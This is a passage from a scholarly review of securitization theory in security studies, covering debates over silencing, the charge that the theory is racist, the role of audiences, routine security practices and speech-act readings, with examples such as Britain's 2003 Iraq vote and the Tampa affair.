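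Disablement and frustration differ in how far the speaker gets. The labourers who write to parliament make a securitizing move, but nobody accepts it. Those at the hearing do not even make the move, although they may use the same words as the prime minister. A researcher who relies on the official record would find no trace of their attempt.

Bertrand writes of structural exclusion, so "frustration" applies only where people repeatedly fail to have their claims accepted because of who they are. If every failure to accept a claim counted as silencing, members of parliament would silence the prime minister when they vote to keep the hearings. This restriction makes it hard to identify frustration from a single case.

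Bertrand argues that having someone with a voice speak for those without one repeats the problem. She relies on Spivak, who distinguished two meanings of "represent" that have separate words in German. *Vertreten* is to speak for someone, as a member of parliament does, and *darstellen* is to portray someone, as a painter does. Intellectuals who claim only to portray the oppressed may also be speaking for them without admitting it. Spivak's best-known example is the British ban on widow-burning in India, which she summed up as "white men are saving brown women from brown men". The British spoke for the widows, and so did Indian defenders of the custom, who said that the women wanted to die. Neither side left a record of what the widows thought.

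Spivak's essay ends with a young woman in Calcutta, Bhubaneswari Bhaduri, who killed herself in 1926. She belonged to an armed independence group and had been unable to carry out an assassination. She waited until she was menstruating, so that her body would show she had not died because of an illicit pregnancy. Decades later, her relatives still remembered her death as a case of illicit love.

Bertrand's example is the sexual assaults in Cologne on New Year's Eve 2015. By February 2016 people had filed 1,054 criminal complaints. The state parliament's inquiry covered both the assaults and the question of "lawless areas" in the region, and much of the public argument was about refugees. Monika Hauser, a doctor who campaigns against sexual violence in war, objected that racism did not help either. A researcher could correctly describe all this as politicians securitizing migration on Germany's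 behalf. In that account, the women would appear as people to protect and the migrants as the threat, and neither group would have much to say.

Bertrand extends her objection to well-meaning critics of the theory, since they too speak for the people whose silence they want to point out. Taken strictly, the objection also applies to her own article. The problem resembles Huysmans's dilemma about writing on security. Keeping quiet solves neither problem, and Spivak did not recommend it. A scholar can, however, make clear when she is speaking for someone and on what evidence.

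Bertrand's last complaint is that a reputation for being critical helps to hide the theory's own part in marginalising people. Textbooks list the theory among the critical approaches to security, so readers expect it to expose relations of power.

### The charge of racism

In August 2019, the journal *Security Dialogue* published "Is Securitization Theory Racist?" by Alison Howell and Melanie Richter-Montpetit. According to University Post, the University of Copenhagen's newspaper, they went much further than Bertrand, arguing that the theory cannot be fixed because racism is so integral to it. They wanted security studies to abandon both the theory and the word "securitization".

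Howell and Richter-Montpetit treat racism as a system of power that can shape a theory whatever its makers intend, and they say they are not indicting any individual author. In their reading, the theory presents normal politics as reasoned, civilised dialogue and securitization as a possible slide back towards a "state of nature", the condition of people without government. They argue that it places Europe at the civilised end of this scale and Africa at the other, as a place of "primal anarchy" where everything is securitized, and that it leaves out the violence of European colonialism and of ordinary liberal politics. They draw on the philosopher Charles Mills, who argued in *The Racial Contract* (1997) that the classic social contract theorists relied on racial distinctions when they imagined the state of nature.

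They supported this with passages from the 1998 book and from *Regions and Powers*, a 2003 book by Buzan and Wæver. One passage describes desecuritization as progress that has gone furthest in the West, especially within the European Union. Another, at the start of the 2003 book's chapter on Africa, raises the hypothesis that without a strong state, life will be "nasty, brutish, and short". They also pointed to references to Robert Kaplan's article on "the coming anarchy" and Samuel Huntington's "clash of civilizations", and to discussions of policing and the war on drugs that did not mention race.

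Wæver and Buzan (2020) answered in *Racism, Reading and Responsibility*, a 98-page supplement to their short reply in the journal. They called the charge of racism libellous and the method "deepfake", meaning that Howell and Richter-Montpetit had cut about a thousand pages into fragments and put them together to say something new. Wæver and Buzan thought the journal should retract the article.

Part of the dispute is about what the texts say, and on this Wæver and Buzan have a strong case. The passage about progress in the West comes from a section of the 1998 book that sets out a traditionalist argument against the School's own position. The section goes on to call the liberal approach "arguably not the best" and to say that it served Western economic power at the expense of weaker countries. Howell and Richter-Montpetit attributed a long quotation about the state of nature to Wæver, but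 it was by Marina Sbisà, and he had used it as an epigraph. A scholar may reasonably ask why an author chose an epigraph, but cannot reasonably present it as the author's own words. The references to Huntington were mostly examples of securitization, and the 2003 book criticises his theory directly.

Wæver and Buzan also deny that Europe is the theory's model of peaceful politics. All four cases in the 1995 chapter are about Europe, and they mainly show how easily people there were turning new issues into security problems. The School argues that Europe desecuritized relations between its states by treating its own violent past as the threat.

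They overstate their case when they write that Hobbes does not figure in the introduction of their key concepts. Wæver quoted him in 1995 to explain the sovereign's right to judge what threatens the peace. That is a different part of Hobbes's thought from the state of nature, so the quotation does little to support the charge.

They also accept that critics may fairly object to the Hobbesian sentence about Africa, and that other phrases could prompt a discussion of "civilizationism", the ranking of peoples by how civilised they are. But they say this would embarrass the two of them without showing a fault in securitization theory, because the 2003 book mainly develops a different theory about regions and appeared years after the key concepts. In the shorter reply, they list Bosnia after the Cold War among "white" examples of anarchy to show that the term was not racial. This argument is weaker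 than it looks, because Western Europeans have not always regarded people from the Balkans as white on the same terms as themselves.

### Is the problem in the theory's structure?

Howell and Richter-Montpetit claimed that racism is part of the theory's foundations, so they needed to show more than bad passages. Whether they are right depends on what "normal politics" means. Wæver and Buzan answer that it means whatever is normal in a given society before somebody claims an exception. The 1998 book says that every society, liberal or not, has rules, and that a speaker can securitize an issue by placing it outside them. By this definition, normal politics is not civilised dialogue, and the theory does not rank societies by how much of it they have.

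This answer is convincing about the definition of securitization but less so about the School's preference for desecuritization. Wæver and Buzan call normal politics an intentionally unspecified backdrop, yet Wæver took the theory's political vision from Arendt, whose idea of politics was demanding. Howell and Richter-Montpetit object that Arendt drew on racist German anthropology. Wæver and Buzan dismiss this as guilt by association, and a scholar can indeed use an idea without accepting everything its author believed. But if Arendt's idea of politics gives a reason to prefer desecuritization, it matters who could take part in politics as she imagined it.

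The preference is harder to defend where ordinary politics is itself violent. Suppose that the police in the farming valley have beaten migrant labourers for decades without anyone declaring an emergency. A researcher using the theory has no securitizing move to study, unless she can trace the beatings to an old one that has become routine. If the army takes over the wells and later leaves, the drought has been desecuritized, but the labourers still face police beatings. Howell and Richter-Montpetit similarly note that governments have used social services in counter-terrorism programmes aimed at Muslims. Wæver and Buzan reply that researchers can analyse such programmes with the theory, and can combine it with a theory of race. They say that their critics showed only what the theory has not done, rather than what it cannot do.

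That distinction is fair, and Howell and Richter-Montpetit did not meet the standard it sets. They set aside existing studies that use securitization to analyse racism without examining them, because they considered the underlying theory already tainted. They also did not explain how a passage in a 2003 book could be the foundation of concepts from 1995. Wæver and Buzan compare the article unfavourably with a 2013 study by Errol Henderson, who traced how racist ideas about anarchy entered particular theories of international relations. But Wæver and Buzan did not explain why the School's own books covered routine racial violence so little if the theory was well suited to studying it. They are right that a minimal theory cannot mention everything, but its users also learn from its examples what to look for.

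### Hansen's reply and the aftermath

Howell and Richter-Montpetit had also criticised Hansen, in a single paragraph, for failing to notice the theory's racist foundations and for an "Orientalist imaginary", a stereotyped Western picture of the East, in her mermaid article. Hansen (2020) replied in *Are 'core' feminist critiques of securitization theory racist?* in March 2020, two months before Wæver and Buzan. The argument of her 2000 article does not depend on Pakistan, because a woman in Denmark whose husband will kill her if she calls the police is in the same position. But by using honour killings in a Muslim country as its main example, the article gave readers a picture close to the one Spivak had warned about, of brown women in danger from brown men.

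The argument soon spread beyond the journal. *Statement by the Department of International Relations, University of Sussex* expressed deep concern about attacks on Howell and Richter-Montpetit's integrity and about pressure on journals to retract articles on race and colonialism. In *It isn't just about Wæver and Buzan* (Duck of Minerva, 2020), Jarrod Hayes agreed that scholars should examine the theory for racial assumptions but thought the two critics had started from a conclusion that left no middle ground. He worried about doctoral students and junior scholars who used the theory, including those from outside the West and those who used it to study race. He also noted that Patricia Owens, whose criticism of Arendt's racism the two critics cited, had stopped well short of calling Arendt's work irredeemable.

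Later work has moved away from the disputed quotations. In *Can securitization theory be saved from itself?*, Gomes and Marques (2021) considered from a decolonial and feminist position whether the theory can be repaired. Machold and Charrett argue that adding race to the list of topics that security scholars study is not enough, because the field's neglect of racism involves more than a lack of attention.

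*Unmasking the racism of orthodox international relations/international political economy theory* (2022) takes up a passing remark from the dispute, that Eurocentrism is different from racism and less serious. It argues that Eurocentrism is a form of racism, based on culture instead of biology. If so, Wæver and Buzan conceded more than they meant to when they said that earlier critics were more accurate in finding a problematic Eurocentrism in the theory. Wæver and Buzan object that such a broad definition of racism would make almost the whole discipline racist and leave scholars without a word for people who openly advocate white supremacy.

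## From 2005: audience, context and securitization as persuasion

Hansen and Bertrand wrote about people whose claims no audience accepts. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde had made acceptance the test of securitization in 1998, but they did not explain why audiences accept the claims they do. From 2005, several scholars tried to explain this by treating securitization as persuasion, and asked who persuades whom, in what circumstances and with what advantages. This is the sociological reading of the theory. In the rival illocutionary reading, securitization is a conventional act that changes rights and duties.

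### Balzacq's objections to the speech act

Thierry Balzacq set out the sociological reading in "The Three Faces of Securitization" (2005). He thought speech act theory was a poor guide to how officials talk about security, and observed that many security claims break Austin's sincerity rule because officials choose their words for effect. He concluded that scholars should study a security claim as a strategic move to persuade a particular audience.

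For Austin, though, an insincere speech act is still performed, so Balzacq's point holds only in a more modest form. If speakers adapt their claims to their listeners, a theory based only on the form of the claim cannot explain why they prefer one version to another.

Balzacq also objected that words do not create every danger. Talking about a typhoon does not change the typhoon, although it may change whether people leave their homes. Circumstances outside a speech therefore affect how people receive it. A mayor can more easily persuade residents to evacuate once the wind is rising. The Copenhagen School had been wary of letting objective facts back into the theory, but acknowledging an approaching storm does not require taking a view on whether migrants threaten a nation.

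From these objections, Balzacq drew three assumptions about what makes a securitizing move work. Success depends on the audience, whose feelings, needs and existing beliefs the speaker has to address. It depends on the context, so speakers wait for a moment when people are ready to recognise the threat. It also depends on the listeners' power as well as the speaker's, since listeners may control something the speaker needs. Balzacq distinguished moral support, such as the public's approval of a war, from the formal support of whichever body can authorise it. A government wants both. In his view, a state can go to war without the approval of the United Nations Security Council but still needs that of its own legislature.

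Balzacq later moved even further from the single utterance, defining securitization as an assemblage of practices in which a speaker uses metaphors, images, stereotypes, emotions and policy tools to make an audience feel that something is critically vulnerable. He also held that securitization cannot both happen in the utterance and depend on what the audience decides. Defenders of the speech act reply that he merges the illocutionary act with its perlocutionary effect.

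### Stritzel on text, discourse and position

In 2007, Stritzel divided the theory into an internalist and an externalist version. In the internalist version, which he found mainly in Wæver's early papers, words have a force of their own. He linked this to Judith Butler's idea that a speech act can create the authority it seems to rely on. For example, an unknown officer declares an emergency, people obey, and the officer is in charge from then on. In the externalist version, words have force only because of existing social relations and ways of talking, so people obey the officer because they are already used to obeying someone in uniform.

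Stritzel took the externalist side, partly because he found the School's account of speaker and audience too vague to use in research. In a case study, it is often unclear which of several audiences matters most or when an audience has been persuaded. He also doubted that the model fits a dictatorship, where acceptance may not be voluntary.

His alternative has three parts. The text is the threat claim itself, including any images and sounds. The discourse is the stock of stories, comparisons and assumptions that people already use to make sense of such claims. Positional power is a speaker's ability to influence what others believe, whether through office or by working behind the scenes. A claim is more likely to prevail if it fits the existing discourse and its backers have positional power. A forceful text can also change how people talk and so improve its backers' position.

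Stritzel illustrated this with organized crime in the United States, which officials built up into a national threat between the early 1950s and the late 1960s. Much of the claim's force came from a "mafia mystique" that mixed fear with fascination. Italian stories of honour and violence had reached America and combined with memories of Prohibition. Hollywood added the Thompson machine gun, the gangster suit and the accent, and Al Capone came to stand for the idea that a single charismatic boss ran crime like a corporation. These images fit an older religious view of New York and Chicago as places of sin. The main securitizing actor, the Federal Bureau of Narcotics, was less visible and less respected than the FBI, but it controlled much of the information and long influenced the debate from the background.

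A founding speech act would be hard to find in this case, and the framework explains well why nobody needed one. But Stritzel left it to case studies to determine which of the three parts matters most, and here all three favoured securitization. A better test would be a case in which a well-placed agency told a frightening and familiar story but convinced nobody.

In *Security and the problem of context*, Felix Ciută (2009) argued that the meaning of security can vary from one setting to another, which the Copenhagen School rules out by tying security to survival. For Balzacq and Stritzel, context mostly affects whether a claim succeeds, but Ciută thought it also affects what people are claiming.

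### McDonald's three kinds of narrowness

McDonald (2008), in *Securitization and the Construction of Security*, argued that the framework is too narrow in the form of act it studies, the context it considers and its view of what the act does. The criticism about form, which is close to Hansen's, is that the School concentrates on speech, mostly by political leaders, and so misses images, bureaucratic practices and people without a platform. McDonald added that images are also hard to fit in because the School treats a securitizing actor as someone who deliberately seeks emergency measures, and a television station that broadcasts footage of an attack may not be seeking any.

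Critics who stress context object that the School looks for a moment at which an issue becomes a security issue. In August 2001, the Norwegian cargo ship *Tampa* rescued more than 400 asylum seekers trying to reach Australia. The Australian government sent the military to keep the ship out, set aside parts of international refugee law and described asylum seekers as an immediate threat. The public accepted this. Within about two months, Australia had seen securitizing moves, audience consent and extraordinary measures, so the case seems to fit the 1998 framework perfectly.

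But McDonald pointed out that Australians had arguably been hearing asylum seekers described as a danger since at least the mid-1990s. The nationalist politician Pauline Hanson campaigned against immigration, and the government locked up asylum seekers in detention centres. These earlier events may simply explain why the government's claims succeeded in 2001. It would be worse for the School if the securitization had already happened gradually, because a researcher who starts with the *Tampa* would then be starting too late.

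McDonald's most basic complaint is about the nature of the act. The School studies how people designate threats and treats that as the whole of security, but people also argue about what security is and whom it is for. In the 1990s, Turkey used security to justify abuses against Kurds, and Amnesty International responded with a report called *Turkey: No Security Without Human Rights*. Amnesty was competing with the Turkish government over what security meant. Its campaign was not desecuritization, because it was not trying to stop the issue from being treated as a matter of security.

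The School could reply that it never claimed to explain everything people do with the idea of security. McDonald largely accepts this. He thinks the framework is still useful and objects mainly to scholars who use "securitization" as shorthand for the whole process by which security gets its meaning.

### Parliament and the public in Britain, 2003

If success depends on the audience, researchers need to know who the audience is. Roe (2008), in *Actor, audience(s) and emergency measures*, used Balzacq's two kinds of support to study Britain's decision to join the invasion of Iraq. Tony Blair's government had presented Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction as a pressing danger, most famously in a September 2002 dossier. On 15 February 2003, hundreds of thousands of people marched through London against a war. On 18 March, the House of Commons rejected, by 396 to 217, an amendment saying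 that the case for war had not yet been established. It then voted by 412 to 149 to support the use of "all means necessary" to disarm Iraq. The invasion began two days later.

Roe found that the public's moral support can be valuable to a government, but that Parliament's formal support was decisive. He separated a stage of identification, in which the audience accepts that there is a threat, from a stage of mobilization, in which it accepts the measures. The Commons motion covered both, since it recognised Iraq's weapons as a threat to international peace and backed force. Someone on the London march could consistently accept that the weapons were a threat and still reject the use of force. That position is hard to fit into the 1998 definition, in which accepting the threat includes accepting that it justifies emergency measures.

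*WMD WMD WMD*, an article about the same war, attributes the securitization of Iraq to the ritual repetition of an ambiguous phrase. "Weapons of mass destruction" covers both a nuclear bomb and a shell filled with mustard gas, so people could repeat it without settling which of these Iraq was supposed to have. Persuasion may not be the best description of what happened, because an audience can pick up a phrase without weighing an argument.

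### How many audiences?

Mark Salter thought it was a mistake to look for a single audience. In 2008, drawing on the sociologist Erving Goffman's analysis of social life as theatre, he distinguished four settings for a securitizing move: popular, elite, technocratic and scientific. Each has its own rules about who may speak, what they may say and what counts as convincing. Ministers listen for political consequences, auditors check whether an agency is fulfilling its mandate, and scientists want evidence, so the same claim can succeed in one setting and fail in another.

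Salter's case was the Canadian Air Transport Security Authority, which the government created after the September 2001 attacks to screen air passengers. In 2005 and 2006 the authority argued that the terrorist threat required it to become more of a counter-terrorism agency, with access to intelligence and more freedom in how it screened people. In the elite setting, an advisory panel and the transport minister accepted the threat but refused the new powers. In the technocratic setting, the auditor-general took the existing mandate as given and would not discuss a wider one. Academics at seminars on risk said nobody could calculate the likelihood of an attack well enough to manage it as a technical matter, so the decisions had to remain political.

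The public was more willing, and expected the authority to have powers that the government was declining to give it. When a newspaper reporter repeatedly walked into restricted areas of Montreal's airport, people blamed the authority, although it was not responsible for the places he got through. Salter therefore treated success as a matter of degree, asking how far people debate the issue politically, whether they accept the threat and the solution, and whether the speaker gains new powers. The authority largely convinced people of the threat but had little success in gaining new powers.

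Ori Wertman and Christian Kaunert thought that such lists of audiences could be extended indefinitely without showing whose support is essential. They proposed a rule in *The Audience in Securitization Theory* (2022), published by the Institute for National Security Studies in Tel Aviv. The legal audience is whoever the state's rules authorize to approve the measure. The political audience is anyone whose support the law does not require but the securitizing actor or the legal audience considers essential. An absence of objection can be enough.

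Wertman and Kaunert's clearest case is the start of the Six-Day War. In May 1967, Egypt moved its army across the Suez Canal and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. Israel's generals told the government that this threatened the country's existence and proposed to strike first. The government, which was the legal audience, agreed about the threat but would not approve a strike without American support. This made the United States a political audience. To get that support, the government had to make the case to Washington, which turned it from an audience into a securitizing actor. Wertman and Kaunert call this "positional duality".

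The rule can produce different results in similar situations. In 1981 Menachem Begin, the Israeli prime minister, ordered the bombing of Iraq's nuclear reactor without telling the Americans in advance. In 2007 Ehud Olmert, facing a reactor in Syria, gave great weight to whether Washington would object. Under the rule, the United States was an audience for Olmert but not for Begin, because the two leaders saw the matter differently. The rule helps explain what leaders did, but researchers can seldom apply it until memoirs are published.

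It also makes the audience very wide. In July 1914, the Austrian foreign minister and chief of staff wanted war with Serbia, which they called a threat to the empire's existence. The emperor could declare war on his own authority, but insisted on having the support of the Hungarian prime minister and of Germany. Wertman and Kaunert class both as political audiences. The term suits the Hungarian prime minister, who had a say in the empire's affairs and at first opposed the war. But Germany mainly promised to fight Russia if necessary, and needing an ally's army to carry out a decision is different from needing someone to accept that the decision is legitimate.

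The rule calls into question the usual example of formal support, Parliament's 2003 vote on the Iraq war, because British law did not require a vote. Governments could send troops to war under the royal prerogative, powers that ministers exercise in the monarch's name, and Blair chose to ask the Commons. By Wertman and Kaunert's definitions, the Commons was a political audience. Its support was decisive because Blair had treated it as decisive, which makes it closer to Balzacq's moral support than Roe's conclusion suggests.

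### Bigo and routine practice

Everyone discussed so far assumes that issues become security issues when somebody makes a case to somebody else. Didier Bigo, the leading figure of the Paris School, thinks that most do not. The school studies the police officers, border guards, intelligence analysts and private contractors whom Bigo calls "managers of unease". In McDonald's summary, these professionals turn issues into security issues through everyday work such as surveillance and border control. Immigration became a security issue in Europe largely because it came under the jurisdiction of the police and the military.

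Suppose a government moves its immigration office from the labour ministry to the interior ministry. The new managers come from the police. They take applicants' fingerprints, compare them with lists of suspects and publish the results in the same yearly bulletin as the figures on smuggling and terrorism. No minister has said that the nation's survival is at stake. Ten years later, most people take it for granted that immigration is a matter for the police, and a politician who gives a speech about dangerous migrants is describing arrangements that already exist.

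The Copenhagen School can explain part of this as institutionalized securitization, in which routines rest on an argument won long ago. Bigo makes the stronger claim that there may never have been such an argument. His claim also weakens the idea of the exception, because the fingerprinting is legal, has a budget and breaks no rule. If this is how security normally works, emergency powers are one of its rarer forms and cannot be what distinguishes it from ordinary politics.

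Some scholars concluded that these practices were something other than security. Olaf Corry called them "riskification", in which officials treat a danger as a constant possibility and respond with permanent programmes to make society less vulnerable. Jef Huysmans kept the word "security" and wrote of "little security nothings", small procedures that matter together although none is decisive. He also found it hard to keep decisive acts out of his analysis, and noticed that other scholars who tried kept bringing back powerful decision-makers.

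Wæver asked Huysmans how anyone can recognise security without the fixed form, and the question applies to Bigo too, since welfare offices in some countries also collect fingerprints. Bigo can answer that it depends on who runs the system and what they think they are doing, which a researcher can find out by interviewing them. The drawback, as Floyd notes, is that the Paris School concentrates on security professionals and leaves out everyone else. Bigo's account seems right for border control, where officials have wide discretion and little publicity. It explains less about a decision like Blair's, which thousands of officials prepared but could still have gone the other way on the night of the vote.

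### Three tests of success

Floyd wanted a theory that could include routine measures and still identify a point at which securitization happens. In her 2016 definition, that point is a change of behaviour that the actor justifies by citing the threat. The justification matters because governments adopt policies for many reasons. She objects that Salter's test of new powers cannot show whether officials would have wanted the powers anyway.

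Floyd reserves the term "securitizing actor" for those who can act on the threat or order others to. A pressure group that calls for emergency measures makes a "securitizing request", and a government that grants it is not the group's audience. If a government declares a party a danger to the nation and a militia starts killing its members without instructions, the government has not securitized anything, and the militia has committed a crime or perhaps carried out a securitization of its own.

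The tests disagree about when Britain securitized Iraq's weapons. McDonald had already noted that, depending on how one reads the School, this happened through Blair's public claims, in the vote or at the invasion. Floyd's test adds January 2003, when the defence secretary announced that 26,000 troops would go to the Gulf and ministers justified the deployment by the need to make Iraq disarm.

| Test | When Britain securitized Iraq | If the Commons had voted no and Blair had given up |
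|---|---|---|
| Acceptance, with Parliament as the audience | 18 March 2003, with the vote | It would have failed |
| Acceptance, with the public as the audience | Doubtful, since many people opposed the war | Still doubtful |
| Adoption of extraordinary measures | 20 March, with the invasion | It would have failed |
| Changed behaviour | January, when the government sent troops | It would already have succeeded |

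The last row looks odd, because a government that brought its army home after losing a vote would hardly think it had succeeded. Floyd uses "success" to mean only that a securitization is complete, and she accepts that this can differ from getting what one wanted. When an aggressor backs down after only a warning, the government has no need to act, so by her definition securitization has failed even though the danger is gone.

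Floyd offers this as a reason to drop the audience from the theory. She counts as the audience only those whom the speaker warns or promises to protect. She works through six scenarios and finds no consistent relationship between the audience's response and the outcome. If an aggressor rejects the warning, action becomes more likely. People who reject protection may get it anyway, as she thinks happened to the Iraqis whom the United States said it was freeing in 2003. She suspects that scholars insist on audience acceptance because they dislike securitization and would like to find less of it.

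The scenarios show that neither the aggressor's nor the protected group's consent is decisive, but they do not show this about a parliament's consent. Floyd defines the audience as the person addressed, and on 18 March Blair was addressing the Commons. He warned Saddam Hussein and made a promise to the British public, but he also asked the members for their votes. Floyd's analysis leaves out this request, which is the part of the speech that the acceptance test is about.

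Her test is better at detecting what governments do without seeking anyone's agreement, including much of what Bigo describes, provided that somebody has named a threat. It does not explain well why Blair held a vote he could legally have avoided. To explain that, a researcher needs to know whose agreement he thought he needed.

### Audiences that answer back

In most of these accounts, the audience simply accepts or rejects the claim. *Social Securitization Theory*, a University of Calgary dissertation based on 32 earlier case studies, instead treats securitization as an exchange between policymakers and the people who can authorise or legitimise what they do. In the 1967 case, for example, the Israeli government attached a condition to its acceptance, which changed what happened next.

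*'Return to sender'* (2025), a paper for the British International Studies Association's conference, describes audiences that go further and make security claims themselves. It uses Butler's idea of "counter-speech", in which people turn a speaker's words back on the speaker. During the pandemic, Canadian protesters rejected the government's emergency measures and argued that the measures were an existential threat to freedom. In the School's terms, the audience had become a securitizing actor with a different referent object. Each side was treating the other as an emergency by February 2022, when the government invoked the Emergencies Act in response to the largest of the protests.

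The paper places counter-speech in the gap between a security claim and its effects. A longer gap gives opponents more time to organise a reply, so the paper suggests that gradual securitizations, such as those of climate change or a future pandemic, may provoke more counter-speech. The border officials Bigo describes are a reason to doubt this. Their work is as gradual as anything in the literature, but it has met comparatively little counter-speech, probably because few people noticed there was anything to answer.

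## From 2008: the defence of the speech act reading

In the sociological reading, the success of securitization depends on what audiences come to believe. Scholars who kept to speech act theory replied that a security declaration can also change what people have a right or a duty to do, even if it persuades few of them. If so, a researcher who asks only whether the public was convinced may miss the main effect.

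### What the act is made of

Juha Vuori, who teaches international politics at the University of Turku in Finland, wanted a version of the theory that scholars could apply outside liberal democracies. In *Illocutionary Logic and Strands of Securitisation* (2008), he analysed the securitizing act using illocutionary logic, a system that Searle and Daniel Vanderveken published in 1985. It sorts speech acts by their point: to say how things are, to commit the speaker to something, to get others to do something, to bring something about by declaring it, or to express a feeling. Each kind of act also presupposes certain conditions. Someone making a request, for example, presupposes that the hearer can do what she asks and would not obviously do it anyway.

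Vuori treats securitization as a compound act. The speaker claims that something threatens the survival of a referent object, warns of what will happen if nobody stops it, and adds a further act that depends on what she wants. In his doctoral thesis, *How to Do Security with Words* (2011), he describes five such combinations, which he calls strands.

| Aim | Act that follows the claim and the warning | What the speaker needs | Vuori's example |
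|---|---|---|---|
| Putting an issue on the agenda | Urging others to act | An argument | Albert Einstein and other atomic scientists call for international control of atomic energy in 1947 |
| Justifying future acts | Requesting acceptance | An argument | George W. Bush speaks on 12 September 2001 |
| Deterring | Declaring something a threat | Formal authority | The UN Security Council condemns international terrorism later in 2001 |
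| Controlling | Requiring people to act | Formal authority and a reason | NATO invokes its mutual defence clause after the September attacks |
| Justifying past acts | Explaining what the speaker did | An argument | Tony Blair defends the Iraq war in March 2004 |

Wæver's original version, from 1989, is the same as the second strand, except that it ends in a promise instead of a request. A speaker can make a promise on her own, but the hearer decides whether to grant a request, so Vuori's version makes the audience part of the speech act.

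In the drought example, the junior engineer urges, the prime minister requests, and the official who later signs an order to take over the wells requires. The engineer's strand matters because it covers speakers who can do nothing about the threat themselves. Monika Barthwal-Datta had objected that the theory would overlook newspapers in Bangladesh that presented misgovernance as a danger to society. Vuori answers that these newspapers were trying to put the issue on the agenda. This answer brings newspapers into the theory but still leaves out people whose views no newspaper will print.

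Deterrence fits the theory less well. The speaker addresses the threat itself, such as a secessionist group, which only has to be frightened and doesn't have to accept anything. Vuori defines the relevant audience as whoever can give the speaker what she wants. This makes the five strands consistent, but it moves the idea of acceptance far from the 1998 definition.

### Why an autocrat makes the case

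In a democracy, securitization frees a government from ordinary procedure. A ruler who governs by force may have no such procedure to escape, and so seems to have no reason to securitize anything.

Vuori replies that even tyrants need people to carry out their orders, and that those people have to believe in the ruler or at least go along. In 1987 the Malaysian government detained university staff under its Internal Security Act. It had the legal power to do so but still sought public support, because using the power without explanation risked looking like abuse. Every society also has rules. A communist leadership may not answer to voters, but people may expect it to act morally and never make mistakes, and it can use a security argument to excuse its failures.

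Vuori also drops the assumption that securitization always breaks rules. In some socialist systems, the struggle against enemies was a normal part of politics, so an official who denounced a counter-revolutionary was following the rules and helping to maintain the political order.

The practical difficulty with Vuori's method is finding evidence, because it needs texts to analyse. Nicole Jackson found that the governments of Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan made decisions behind closed doors in a constant state of emergency, and Ulla Holm found it hard to tell who was securitizing what in Algeria. The method works best on a closed regime when someone has published the minutes of its meetings.

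It also requires distinguishing three things that often occur together: seeing a threat, securitizing it and acting against it. Each can be present or absent, which gives eight combinations. A government may fear a rebel group and fight it in secret without securitizing it, or securitize an issue and then do nothing. Vuori therefore rejects changed behaviour, the test Floyd proposes, as a test of securitization. He makes a similar point about Ralf Emmers, who wrote that the Bush and Blair governments had failed to securitize Iraq in the eyes of the wider world. Emmers also treated emergency measures as part of success, and the two governments invaded anyway. For Vuori, they lacked legitimacy, and a government can use force without it, though the consequences differ.

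### Wæver on responsibility

By the end of the 2000s, much of the debate was about making the theory easier to test. In *Samtaler om Københavnerskolen*, Gad and Petersen (2012) sorted 28 articles from 2005 to 2009 that discussed the theory critically. The largest group, with nine articles, assessed its empirical validity. They also mention a colleague's advice that the way to write a classic is to state a simple theory and defend it by every available means for a couple of decades. They thought Wæver seemed to be following this advice on speech acts.

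Wæver restated his position in 2011 and again in 2015 in *What kind of theory* (Guzzini, Balzacq and colleagues, 2015), a forum on whether securitization is a theory and, if so, what kind. Stefano Guzzini had proposed treating it as a causal mechanism, and asked what triggers it and what it triggers in turn. Heikki Patomäki saw it as a model of one limited social mechanism. A full causal account would state the conditions under which securitization follows and the effects it has.

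Wæver objected that such an account leaves no room for politics. If a researcher traces every influence on a decision until it looks inevitable, nobody has made the decision and nobody can be held responsible for it. She would also have to record so many interactions that she would end up with a copy of the situation rather than a theory of it. Wæver did not want to return to the lone speaker either, because he thinks people change the status of an issue together, in a process that neither one actor nor society as a whole determines in advance. He took this idea of politics from Arendt.

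In *The theory act* (2015), Wæver adds a moral reason for keeping Austin's theory. Besides influencing each other's states of mind, people who speak to one another establish situations and give one another roles. Only this power makes it possible for "someone weak and without weapons to be listened to and even obeyed". Wæver thinks scholars who acknowledge this power in their theories help defend it against brute force.

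Wæver's argument is stronger against determinism than against sociology. A historian can explain Blair's decision to go to war by citing the intelligence reports and the alliance with Washington, and still hold him responsible because he could have decided otherwise. Balzacq himself says that context strongly influences securitization without determining it. Wæver's wish to leave room for responsibility also does not show that political decisions are open.

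Even so, he identifies a real danger in using context to explain an event after it has happened. A researcher can easily list everything that prepared Australians to accept the government's treatment of the *Tampa* in 2001, but should also ask whether the same list would have been consistent with the government letting the ship land. If it would, the list does not explain the government's decision.

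### Authority that comes from speaking

The 1998 book includes the speaker's authority among the conditions that help a securitizing move succeed. In "Performative Securitization" (2020), Lise Philipsen argues that people can also use security speech to take authority they did not have. She focuses less on what makes a speaker succeed than on what makes it possible to speak security at all and to change what it means, a shift her subtitle describes as one from "conditions of success" to "conditions of possibility".

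Philipsen takes the point about authority from Butler and iterability from Derrida. A claim counts as securitization only if it repeats a form that people recognise, but no repetition is exact, so each one may alter what they understand by security. Failed claims also become part of the setting for later ones, so the junior engineer, whose first warning the ministry denied, could get a hearing in the next drought.

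Philipsen concludes that nobody can finally judge whether a security speech act has succeeded, because its context is never complete. Vuori agrees with her about failed acts but rejects this conclusion. Following Sbisà, he argues that people judge a speech act against a limited context determined by their purposes. A registrar can say at the end of a ceremony whether two people are married, although a court might later annul the marriage. Parliament can likewise say whether it has suspended the hearings.

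Philipsen's account explains outsiders better than a list of conditions does. But an engineer who posts a warning online gains authority only if other people then start to defer to the engineer. Philipsen therefore needs the audience as much as Balzacq does, although in her account the audience mainly grants the speaker standing.

### Acts that change rights and duties

Vuori (2015), in *Securitization Forum*, argues that scholars who study how politicians frame issues still need speech act theory, because framing concerns how people see an issue, while securitization is an event that gives the issue a new status. This status brings rights, responsibilities and authorizations that nobody had before.

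In a 2025 article, Vuori works this out without relying on Derrida. He draws on Sbisà and Searle, whose theories he thinks are more alike than their disagreements suggest.

For Sbisà, a speech act turns one state of affairs into another, and the people involved assign responsibility for the change to the speaker. They also settle, usually without discussing it, what the speaker counts as having done. They assume that Austin's conditions are met unless they have a reason to doubt it, which is why a known liar has more trouble the next time.

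Searle's later work concerns declarations that create social facts when a community accepts them. These facts carry rights and duties, which he calls deontic powers. Some of these powers are written down, like those of citizenship, while others are unwritten, like the obligations between friends or guests at a dinner party.

Vuori adapts Searle's formula for such facts: X has the status Y, and can therefore perform the function F in context C. In the drought, X is the falling reservoir and Y is the status of a security issue. The function F is to release the government from the compensation hearings, and C is the country's political and legal order. Vuori adds that F can change C. Once parliament has suspended the hearings for one drought, that suspension is part of the context in which the next prime minister asks for another.

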